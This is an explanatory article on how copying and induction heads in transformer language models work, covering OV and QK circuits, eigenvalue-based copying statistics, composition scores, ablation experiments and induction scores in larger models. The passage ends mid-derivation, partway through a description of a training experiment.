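# Copying and induction heads in transformers: how weights, attention and inputs decide whether a head copies

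## What an attention head computes, and what it means for it to copy

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Much of the network processes each position separately, and the attention heads are the parts that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers.

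Some attention heads copy, meaning that they draw on an earlier token and raise the probability that the same token comes next. The best-known kind is the induction head, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described in small models. Induction heads continue repetitions. For example, if a text contains "vintage cars" and "vintage" appears again, an induction head makes "cars" more likely to come next.

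Whether a head copies depends on its input as well as its weights. The weights determine what the head would do with a given input, and that input comes from the layers before it. So a head can have weights that are well suited to copying and still write almost nothing, either on one text or on all texts.

### From tokens to logits

The model first looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix, $W_E$. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel and add vectors computed from the current and earlier positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add vectors computed from the current position alone. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. The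 softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising a token's logit by 1 therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by *e*, about 2.7.

Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final logits are also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A head's term for a given token is the dot product of the head's output and that token's unembedding vector, and is called direct logit attribution. When researchers report how many logits a head adds to a token, they usually mean this number. It leaves out the head's indirect effects, which come from changing the input of later layers.

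### The equation of a head

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector that a head receives at position $i$. The head's output there is

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The right-hand formula determines where the head attends. The head multiplies the current vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position up to and including the current one by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score for each position is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The product $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is called the QK circuit.

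The left-hand formula gives the head's output. The head multiplies each vector $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$ and then by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights. The product $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ is called the OV circuit.

Training sets $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, which then stay the same for every text. The attention pattern and the output depend on the text, because both formulas contain $x$. The head computes the query, the key and the value from $x$, and an earlier layer can alter any of them. When an earlier head's output enters the keys of a later head, this is called K-composition.

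Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how the two circuits can be studied separately. Suppose we run the model once, save all the attention patterns, and run it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its inputs, and the OV circuit alone describes what the head does to them. The QK circuit mattered only for producing the patterns in the first run.

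Both circuits use far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has. In the typical model that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works through 64. A head therefore responds to some directions in the stream but not to most of the others. This allows a single position to hold several pieces of information at once, such as which token is there and which token came just before it.

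Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head puts all its attention on a given token. In a head with copying weights, the diagonal entries, which give each token's effect on its own logit, are large and positive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers use summaries such as the signs of its eigenvalues.

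This notion of copying is imprecise, though. Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions of a copying matrix and were not satisfied that any was fully robust. In slightly larger models, they also saw heads that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which seems like a kind of copying, though not of tokens. The table also takes only embeddings as input, whereas a head in a later layer also receives everything that earlier layers have added.

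### The induction rule

An induction head implements the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the head works on sequences of random tokens that no training text contained, because it does not store a table of which tokens go together.

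A single head could not do this from the token embeddings alone. At the second A, the head has to attend to B because B follows the first A, but B's embedding doesn't include which token came before it. A head that compared the current token with the embeddings of earlier tokens would match the first A, one position before B.

Two heads in different layers solve the problem together. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and writes which token it found there into the residual stream. The vector at B therefore records that A came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token and its keys from these records. The current A matches the record at B, so the head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction. The induction head has to be in a later layer because heads in the same layer run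 in parallel and cannot use each other's output. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

This is the minimal version. Some models develop an additional head that attends slightly further back than one token, so the match can cover more context. Models that store positions in the residual stream can also use a different algorithm, which does arithmetic on the positions.

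### A worked example

Suppose the induction head is at the final A in the sequence BOS A B C A, where BOS is a special beginning-of-sequence token that many models put before every text. The head can attend to any of the five positions, including its own. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose a key matching the query scores 6, BOS always scores 3, and every other position scores 0. Suppose also that the value at BOS is zero, and that for any other token the OV circuit adds 5 logits times the attention weight on that token.

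If the previous-token head has added its output at B, the vector there is the sum of the token's embedding and a vector that encodes "preceded by A". The score is linear in the vector at B, so it is the sum of 0 from the embedding and 6 from the added vector. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which gives $e^6\approx403.4$ for B, $e^3\approx20.1$ for BOS and 1 for each of the three other positions. B therefore gets 403.4/426.5, or 94.6%, of the attention, and the head adds about 4.7 to B's logit.

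If we remove the note and change nothing else, the score at B drops to 0. BOS then gets 20.1 out of 24.1, or 83%, of the attention, and B gets 4.2%, which contributes about 0.2 logits.

| Position | Score with the note | Attention | Score without the note | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 3 | 4.7% | 3 | 83.4% |
| A | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 4.2% |
| B | 6 | 94.6% | 0 | 4.2% |
| C | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 4.2% |
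| A (current) | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 4.2% |

If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary and nothing else contributed to the logits, the probability of B would be 97% with the note and 25% without it. The second figure is no better than a blind guess. (A even comes out slightly ahead of B in that run, because it stands at two positions and collects attention at both.)

The induction head has the same weights in both runs, so you can't tell which run copies by inspecting only $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$.

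In the run without the note, most of the attention goes to BOS, where it has no effect. This is useful because attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when nothing matches. Without BOS, the four remaining positions would get 25% each, and the head would add 1.25 logits to B, 1.25 to C and 2.5 to A even though it had found no match.

A position of this kind, which receives most of a head's attention but contributes almost nothing to its output, is called an attention sink. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives the common interpretation that attending to BOS is an approximate "no-op". Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads that attend mainly to the first token when they find no match. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports similar behavior in larger trained models,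 where induction heads attend mainly to BOS in generic text. The sink is not always the first token, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests a practical test for sinks at any position, which is a high attention weight together with a small value vector.

A head that writes almost nothing on a given input, as in the run without the note, is dormant on that input.

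### Structure, activity and dependence

"This model has an induction head" can mean any of three things, none of which guarantees another. The head may be structurally present, meaning that its weights would copy if it received suitable inputs. It may be active on the current text. Or the model's prediction may depend on it.

The evidence for structural presence is in the weights. A researcher has to show that the OV circuit copies, and that the QK circuit gives high scores when a key contains the kind of record that a previous-token head writes. This requires no input text, but it shows only what the head would do if a key contained such a record. In the example, the head is structurally present in both runs, but its presence has no effect in one of them.

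We can tell whether a head is active on a particular text from its activations, the vectors and attention weights that the model computes on that text. The attention pattern alone can mislead. A head with 83% of its attention on BOS may look active but move little information if the value vector there is short. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector at each position, which shows how much the head moves as well as where it attends.

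The most widely used definition of an induction head is behavioural. Olsson and colleagues run a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and test whether the head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and whether its output raises that token's logit (copying). They chose behaviour over weights because analysing the weights is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. They used random tokens because, on natural text, a plain copying head that attends to any plausible next word could be mistaken for an induction head. They note that real heads do not satisfy the two conditions perfectly and that the measurements form a continuum.

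The name "induction head" covers heads identified in quite different ways. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) select heads by prefix matching. They call these "behavioural" induction heads and acknowledge that identifying a true induction head would require mechanistic verification. A high score on repeated random tokens is good evidence that a head can act as an induction head on suitable input, but whether it does so on a newspaper article has to be measured separately.

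Neither weights nor activations are enough to show whether a model's output depends on a component, so the researcher has to intervene. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same component produced on a different input.

In the example, patching can show exactly where the two runs diverge. If we take the key at B from the run with the note and put it into the run without the note, changing nothing else, attention to B rises from 4.2% back to 94.6%. Patching in the opposite direction stops the copying.

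Ablating a head can have a small effect even when the head is copying as strongly as it can, because another head may be copying the same token. Suppose the model has two identical induction heads, each adding 4.7 logits to B. In the four-token vocabulary, B then has a probability of 99.98%, and removing one head lowers it only to 97%.

A large effect also doesn't prove that a head copies. In the one-head version, removing the previous-token head lowers B from 97% to 25%, even though that head never wrote anything in favour of B. Interventions show that a component matters, but we need to examine the activations or the weights to determine what it contributes.

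Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push a real model into states it never reaches on normal text. For example, if a head writes some constant vector on every input, zeroing the head also removes that constant, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with copying. Mean ablation keeps the constant. Later components may also change their output to compensate for a missing one, an effect called self-repair, which makes a small drop in performance hard to interpret. Removing almost any head does some damage, so Crosbie and Shutova compare their ablations with removing random heads from the same layers.

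### Normalisation and position

The equation above omits layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which almost every model applies before an attention head reads the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. These are all fixed operations that can be folded into the head's matrices, except for the division, because the standard deviation varies between positions and texts.

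That can matter for a head that depends on a small note in a large vector. Suppose other components write so much at B that the standard deviation there doubles. The note shrinks to half its size, the match score drops from 6 to 3, and B's share of the attention falls from 94.6% to 46.5%, level with BOS. The value the head reads at B also halves, so B gains about 1.2 logits instead of 4.7, even though the matrices haven't changed. Newer models such as Llama 2 have the same problem because they use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction but keeps an input-dependent division.

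One solution is to remove the normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) produced versions of the GPT-2 models without it. Cross-entropy loss rose by 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. In these versions, direct logit attribution gives a head's exact direct effect.

Position is the other complication. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on where they stand. As García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, write it out, a rotation matrix $R_{j-i}$ ends up between the query and key matrices, so that the score becomes

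$$\frac{(W_Qx_i)^{\top}R_{j-i}\,(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

There is then a separate QK circuit for every distance between the two tokens, so a match that scores 6 at a distance of ten tokens may score differently at a thousand. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) recovers a single fixed matrix by applying the rotation to the input vectors, so the dependence on position remains but is now in the inputs.

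Distance normally doesn't affect the OV circuit, because a token's value is the same however far away it is. García-Castellanos and colleagues propose rotating the values too, and they note that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for different reasons. In that model, distance therefore affects what a head writes as well as where it attends. Elhage and colleagues avoided most of these complications in their original analysis by leaving LayerNorm out of the equations, studying models without MLP layers, and adding position information only to the queries and keys.

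## Copying heads in one- and two-layer models

Elhage and colleagues trained small models that consist of an embedding, one or two attention layers and an unembedding. The models have no MLP layers, so if LayerNorm is set aside, their logits are a sum over routes from input tokens to predictions. Multiplying the weight matrices along a route shows what that route does to any token, without running the model on text. Elhage and colleagues used this method to show that most heads in a one-layer model copy, and to work out how induction heads in a two-layer model attend to the right position.

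### A one-layer model as a set of tables

Write $t_j$ for the token at position $j$, as a column of zeros with a single 1 in that token's row. The logits at position $i$ are then

$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\right)t_j .$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, so it can only help with pairs of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each of the other terms is a path from an earlier token through one head to the prediction.

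The product $M=W_UW_{OV}W_E$ is the full OV circuit, the token-to-token table introduced above. Multiplying it by $t_j$ picks out one column, so each column lists what attending to one source token adds to every logit. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the matrices and puts the source tokens in the rows.)

Suppose the column for "cat" has a 4 in the row for "cat" and zeros elsewhere. A head that puts all its attention on "cat" then multiplies the odds of "cat" against any other token by $e^4$, about 55. With half its attention there, the factor is $e^2$, about 7. If every column looks like this, the head copies whatever it attends to. Copying depends on the size of the diagonal entry relative to the rest of its column, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

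A second table, $W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W_E$, gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. In the one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found that most heads use a very large share of their capacity for copying and attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

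This kind of copying depends on pairings the model learned in training, so it is weaker than induction. The two tables are also independent, so once a head attends to "keep", what it adds to the logits doesn't depend on the current token. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables.

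### Summarising a table by its eigenvalues

To detect copying automatically, Elhage and colleagues turned to eigenvalues. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. This might be a group of related tokens, such as plural words, that raise each other's probability. The summary statistic is

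$$s=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}.$$

The statistic equals 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but increase the denominator, so they pull the statistic towards zero.

A random matrix's eigenvalues are balanced between positive and negative, and many are complex, so the matrix scores close to zero. For a 64-by-64 matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the score typically deviates from zero by only about 0.02. Elhage and colleagues saw a similarly balanced distribution in the OV circuits of randomly initialised models. But in the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying significantly, which agreed with their reading of the full tables.

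The calculation takes little compute even though $M$ is large. A head with 64 dimensions gives $M$ at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues. Because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, one can move $W_UW_O$ to the other end of the product and find them from the 64-by-64 matrix $W_VW_EW_UW_O$.

### A perfect score without copying

Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

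with source tokens in the columns. Because the lower-left entry is zero, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1 and 1, and the statistic is a perfect 1. But attending to token 2 adds 3 to the logit of token 1 and only 1 to the logit of token 2. The head multiplies the odds of the wrong token by $e^2$, about 7.4.

The reason is that the eigenvectors of a matrix need not be at right angles. This matrix has only one eigenvector direction, token 1. Changing the last entry from 1 to 1.1 adds a second eigenvector less than two degrees from the first. The eigenvalues describe what the head does along these two directions, and token 2 is nearly perpendicular to both.

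This is Elhage and colleagues' main reservation. They point out that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can even make some tokens lower their own logits, as in the third table below. They conclude that positive eigenvalues mean "copying on average" and are strong evidence of copying, because they would be unlikely by chance, but aren't proof.

| Full OV circuit | Attending to token 1 adds (to tokens 1, 2) | Attending to token 2 adds (to tokens 1, 2) | Eigenvalues | Statistic | Attended token gains most |
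|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | for both tokens |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | for token 1 only |
| $\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | 4, −2 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 1 | for token 1 only |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 | for neither (tie) |

All four tables get a perfect score, but only the first copies. The second and third favour token 1 whatever the head attends to, and the fourth doesn't change any probabilities.

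Elhage and colleagues also consider looking at the diagonal entries directly. This detects the failure in the third table, where one entry is negative, but not those in the second or fourth. The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues are closely related measures, since both sum to the trace of the matrix. Another alternative is to measure how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or at least how often its own logit is among the few that rise most. The looser version allows for variants of a word that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. Ranking by gain detects all three failures but ignores the size of the gain. Elhage and colleagues found that all these measures indicated copying in their models, and kept the eigenvalue statistic for the rest of the work.

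Later evidence supports that choice for small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues found that, across heads in these models, the statistic correlates well with a copying score measured by running the model.

An individual head can still resemble the counterexample. The LessWrong post *an induction head in disguise* describes a character-level model with 24 heads, trained on texts by Nietzsche. One head scored 0.615 on the statistic, and the next highest scored 0.35. In the top head, attending to a character often raised that character's own logit. However, attending to a closing bracket lowered the closing bracket's logit, and attending to an opening bracket raised it. The head also behaved like an induction head on a handful of hand-written prompts. The statistic therefore picked out a real copying head, but the head's different treatment of brackets was visible only in the individual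 entries.

For larger models, some researchers simplify the statistic further. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements by models given retrieved documents, uses the trace of $M$ to estimate the share of positive eigenvalues. It then refines the estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds how far the eigenvalues can lie from the diagonal entries. The stated reason is that computing eigenvalues for large matrices takes a lot of computation, although the reordering described above avoids most of it. The trace is also a loose guide to the share. For example, one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of −1 give a positive trace, though most of the eigenvalues are negative.

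### How the matching signal enters the keys

In a two-layer model, an earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what information it moves.

Induction needs K-composition. Suppose a first-layer head $p$ attends entirely to the previous token. After the first layer, the vector at position $j$ is

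$$x_j=W_Et_j+W^{p}_{OV}W_E\,t_{j-1}+\dots,$$

where the dots stand for the other first-layer heads. The second-layer head computes its attention score for position $j$ from $x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j$. If we take only the embedding on the query side and substitute $x_j$ on the key side, we get

$$t_i^{\top}\left(W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W_E\right)t_j+t_i^{\top}\left(W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W^{p}_{OV}W_E\right)t_{j-1}+\dots$$

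In the first term, the head compares the current token with the token at $j$, as in a one-layer model. In the second term, it compares the current token with the one before $j$. The matrix in the second term's brackets has a row and a column for every token. If its diagonal is large and positive, position $j$ gets a high score when the token before it matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the QK version of a copying matrix.

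In the earlier example, BOS A B C A, the score of 6 at B is this table's diagonal entry for A, and the score of 0 at C is the entry for the pair A and B.

With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key each have 13 sources (the embedding and the 12 heads), so the attention score is a sum of 169 terms. The matching term is one of these, and we need evidence that it dominates.

### Measuring composition

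Elhage and colleagues first measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. Let $W$ be the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $R$ the one through which the later head reads. The composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For K-composition, $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$ and $W$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head does not read, $RW$ is zero and so is the score.

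Even unrelated heads overlap a little. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two randomly oriented matrices score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Two heads that use the same 64 dimensions, all with equal strength, score only 0.125. A raw score can therefore be small but still well above chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

In the original diagram of the two-layer model, the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

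The authors later found a bug in the code behind the diagram. To save time, the code had reordered the matrices before taking the norm. Reordering a product in this way preserves the eigenvalues but can change the norm. For example, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is 0. The code had in effect measured how far an induction head's query uses the same directions into which the previous-token head writes, which is a more specific property than general composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is just as important, but there is more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

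A later head can have a high composition score without attending to positions where the tokens match, because reversing the sign of $W$ leaves the score unchanged but makes the head avoid those positions. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses two other measures on two-layer models. The first is the strength of the diagonal of $W_{QK}W_{OV}$, which is closer to a test for matching. The second compares the directions that the two heads use and takes the best-aligned pair, so it can be high even when the heads share only one direction.

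The composition score also doesn't measure how much the model uses the directions that two heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises this problem for a related measure, the similarity between two heads' OV matrices, and proposes weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it on real text. The same problem arises when researchers map a whole model by computing the composition score for every pair of heads.

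### Does the matching term drive the attention?

Elhage and colleagues then computed the eigenvalue statistic for two tables per head: the matching table from K-composition and the full OV circuit. On a plot of one statistic against the other, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are strongly positive. They had selected these heads for their high K-composition, and they considered whether this made the result circular. But the selection used only the size of the product, which could just as well have been large with negative eigenvalues, and it did not favour positive OV circuits.

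Elhage and colleagues also tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads behaved as the account predicts. Olsson and colleagues report that, across heads in small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score correlates well with the trace of the matching term.

This evidence shows that the weights and the behaviour agree, but not that one causes the other. In their main ablation experiment, Elhage and colleagues tested V-composition with the attention patterns frozen, so they could not test the matching term. They found that V-composition contributed little in this model and that the second-layer heads had a larger direct effect on the logits than the first-layer heads.

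*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, provides a more direct test in another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. In causal scrubbing, researchers start with an explanation of how a model works. They replace every input that should not matter under that explanation with the corresponding input from a different text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

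The researchers tested the model on tokens after which induction tends to help. Its loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the two induction heads on unrelated text. They then asked how much of this 0.053 difference each part of the standard account restores. In the simplest version, the query and value come only from the token embeddings, and the key comes only from the previous-token head.

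| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average attention of all first-layer heads to the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also using the last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Running the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads unchanged | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
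| Treating the "same-token" heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The 79% for the key is good evidence for K-composition, because the induction heads recovered most of their benefit even when the researchers kept only what the first-layer head wrote about the immediately preceding token. The largest gap was for the query. Three first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token, and so they alter that token's representation before the induction heads read it, but a query made from the raw embedding does not include this change.

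The matching table above makes the same simplification, because it starts from the embedding on the query side. It shows the main mechanism, but a fuller account of these heads has to include several other first-layer heads. The scrubbing experiment used a different model from the one Elhage and colleagues analysed, so its percentages don't carry over directly. Still, in the corrected composition diagram, induction heads also appear to draw on more than one previous-token head.

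### The same spectra in a name-copying task

Researchers still use these tools on small models. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on a reduced version of the indirect object identification task. In the full task, a sentence such as "When John and Mary … John gave … to" should end with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The reduced version has six names and two special tokens. A typical input is a start token, John, Mary, John and a separator called MID, and the model should then predict Mary.

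A one-layer model with a single head failed because the head divided its attention about equally between the two names at the start. Its OV circuit did copy, since each name strongly raised its own logit, but with equal attention each name got a probability of about 50%.

With two heads of half the size, the model was always right. Head 0 attended to the two names at the start and raised the scores of both. Head 1 put about half its attention on the repeated name and nearly a quarter on each of the first two, and its output pointed mostly towards the correct name and away from the wrong one. When the model added the two outputs, their contributions to the wrong name cancelled.

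Adhikari computed the same ratio of eigenvalue sums for both circuits of each head:

| Head | OV circuit | QK circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Head 1 | 0.55 | −0.65 |

The OV values fit the heads' different roles. By this measure, head 0 is a pure copying head, and head 1 mixes copying with subtraction. The ratio weights eigenvalues by their size and can be negative, so it isn't the fraction of positive eigenvalues, although Adhikari describes it that way. Half of the eigenvalues used to calculate the 0.55 are positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts.

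The QK values are harder to interpret. Adhikari takes the −0.65 as a sign that head 1 suppresses attention, but the eigenvalues summarise the scores for all pairs of tokens, including many that don't affect the answer. The model answers at MID, and in a one-layer model only the query from that position affects the answer. Position also matters a great deal. Head 0 still attended to the first two names when Adhikari replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six, so it selects them almost entirely by position.

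Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and tested composition by subtracting the first layer's output from one of the second head's inputs at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition. This model solves its task mainly by changing the second head's query and value, whereas the induction heads of Elhage and colleagues depend on changes to the key. The model was tested on its training set, and each batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect accuracy doesn't show that the circuit would work with names or sentence patterns outside that set.

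## Induction scores in larger models, and what removing the heads shows

In a two-layer model without MLP layers, a researcher can multiply the weight matrices to calculate how a previous-token head's output affects an induction head's keys. In a model with forty layers, the keys of one late head depend on the output of every earlier head and MLP layer, which makes the calculation far harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore studied behaviour instead of weights. They scored each head on where it attends and what it writes, then removed heads from small models to see how much worse the predictions became. Much of the later work on larger models uses only the attention score, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions depend on the head. Experiments that remove high-scoring heads have given conflicting results.

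### Scoring where a head attends

The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, comes from the test with repeated random tokens. It is the average attention that a head pays, at each token of the repeat, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as follows for a block of $N$ tokens that occurs twice:

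$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1}A_{i,\,i-N+1}.$$

Here $i$ is a position in the second copy, $i-N$ is the earlier occurrence of the same token, and $i-N+1$ is the position just after it. In the sequence A B C A B C, $N$ is 3. If the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first B from the second A, and 0.7 on the first C from the second B, its score is 0.8. On the 1,000-token blocks that Bajaj and colleagues use, a head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.0007.

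Olsson and colleagues use blocks of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. They repeat each block four times, put a start token in front, and average the score over ten such sequences. Their published definition describes attention to tokens that were followed by the current token, which is backwards. The explanation after it makes clear that they mean attention to the token that induction would predict next.

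With four copies, a head can have up to three correct positions to attend to. Even a perfect head could not score above 0.5 if the score were a plain average over all those attention weights. Olsson and colleagues report a score of 0.94 for one head, so they must have calculated it another way, such as by adding up the attention on all the correct positions.

Such details make it risky to compare scores across papers. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, with a few as high as 0.98. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean score of 0.34 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and say that most heads in their models have similar scores. The papers use different test sequences, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They probably compute different quantities, even if their formulas suggest otherwise.

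### Scoring what a head writes

The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repetition. Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output into logits, subtract the mean, and set negative values to zero, leaving only the tokens the head favours. They then compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sample. They rescale the result to run from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the token it attends to.

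The authors acknowledge that they forgot to put a start token in front of the sequence in this test. Without one, some heads that do match prefixes on real text get abnormally low scores, probably because many heads use the first token as an attention sink and behave differently when an ordinary token is there.

In both small and large models, heads with a high prefix-matching score tend to have a high copying score too. But the two can come apart, as three heads from a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters show:

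| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying head | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Pattern-matching head | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Translation head | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on the same sentence in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation came next, and its attention moved off the diagonal where the word order differed. Its output did not always directly raise the logit of the correct translation. They guess that later layers have to process the output, in which case a direct measure of copying would miss part of what the head does.

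The pattern-matching head worked on lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. The head counts as an induction head because of its behaviour on random tokens, but on this text it matches categories of words, even when the words are new.

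### The abrupt appearance in training

Olsson and colleagues measured 34 models at many points during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models, this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

The models' use of context improved in the same window. The measure was the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, and then stayed roughly constant. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss.

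Individual predictions changed as one would expect from induction. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The two changes happen at the same time, but this does not prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that use context. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots, compared with 200 for each small model.

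To get closer to a cause, they changed the architecture so that one head could do induction alone. Each head received a trainable number $\alpha$, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

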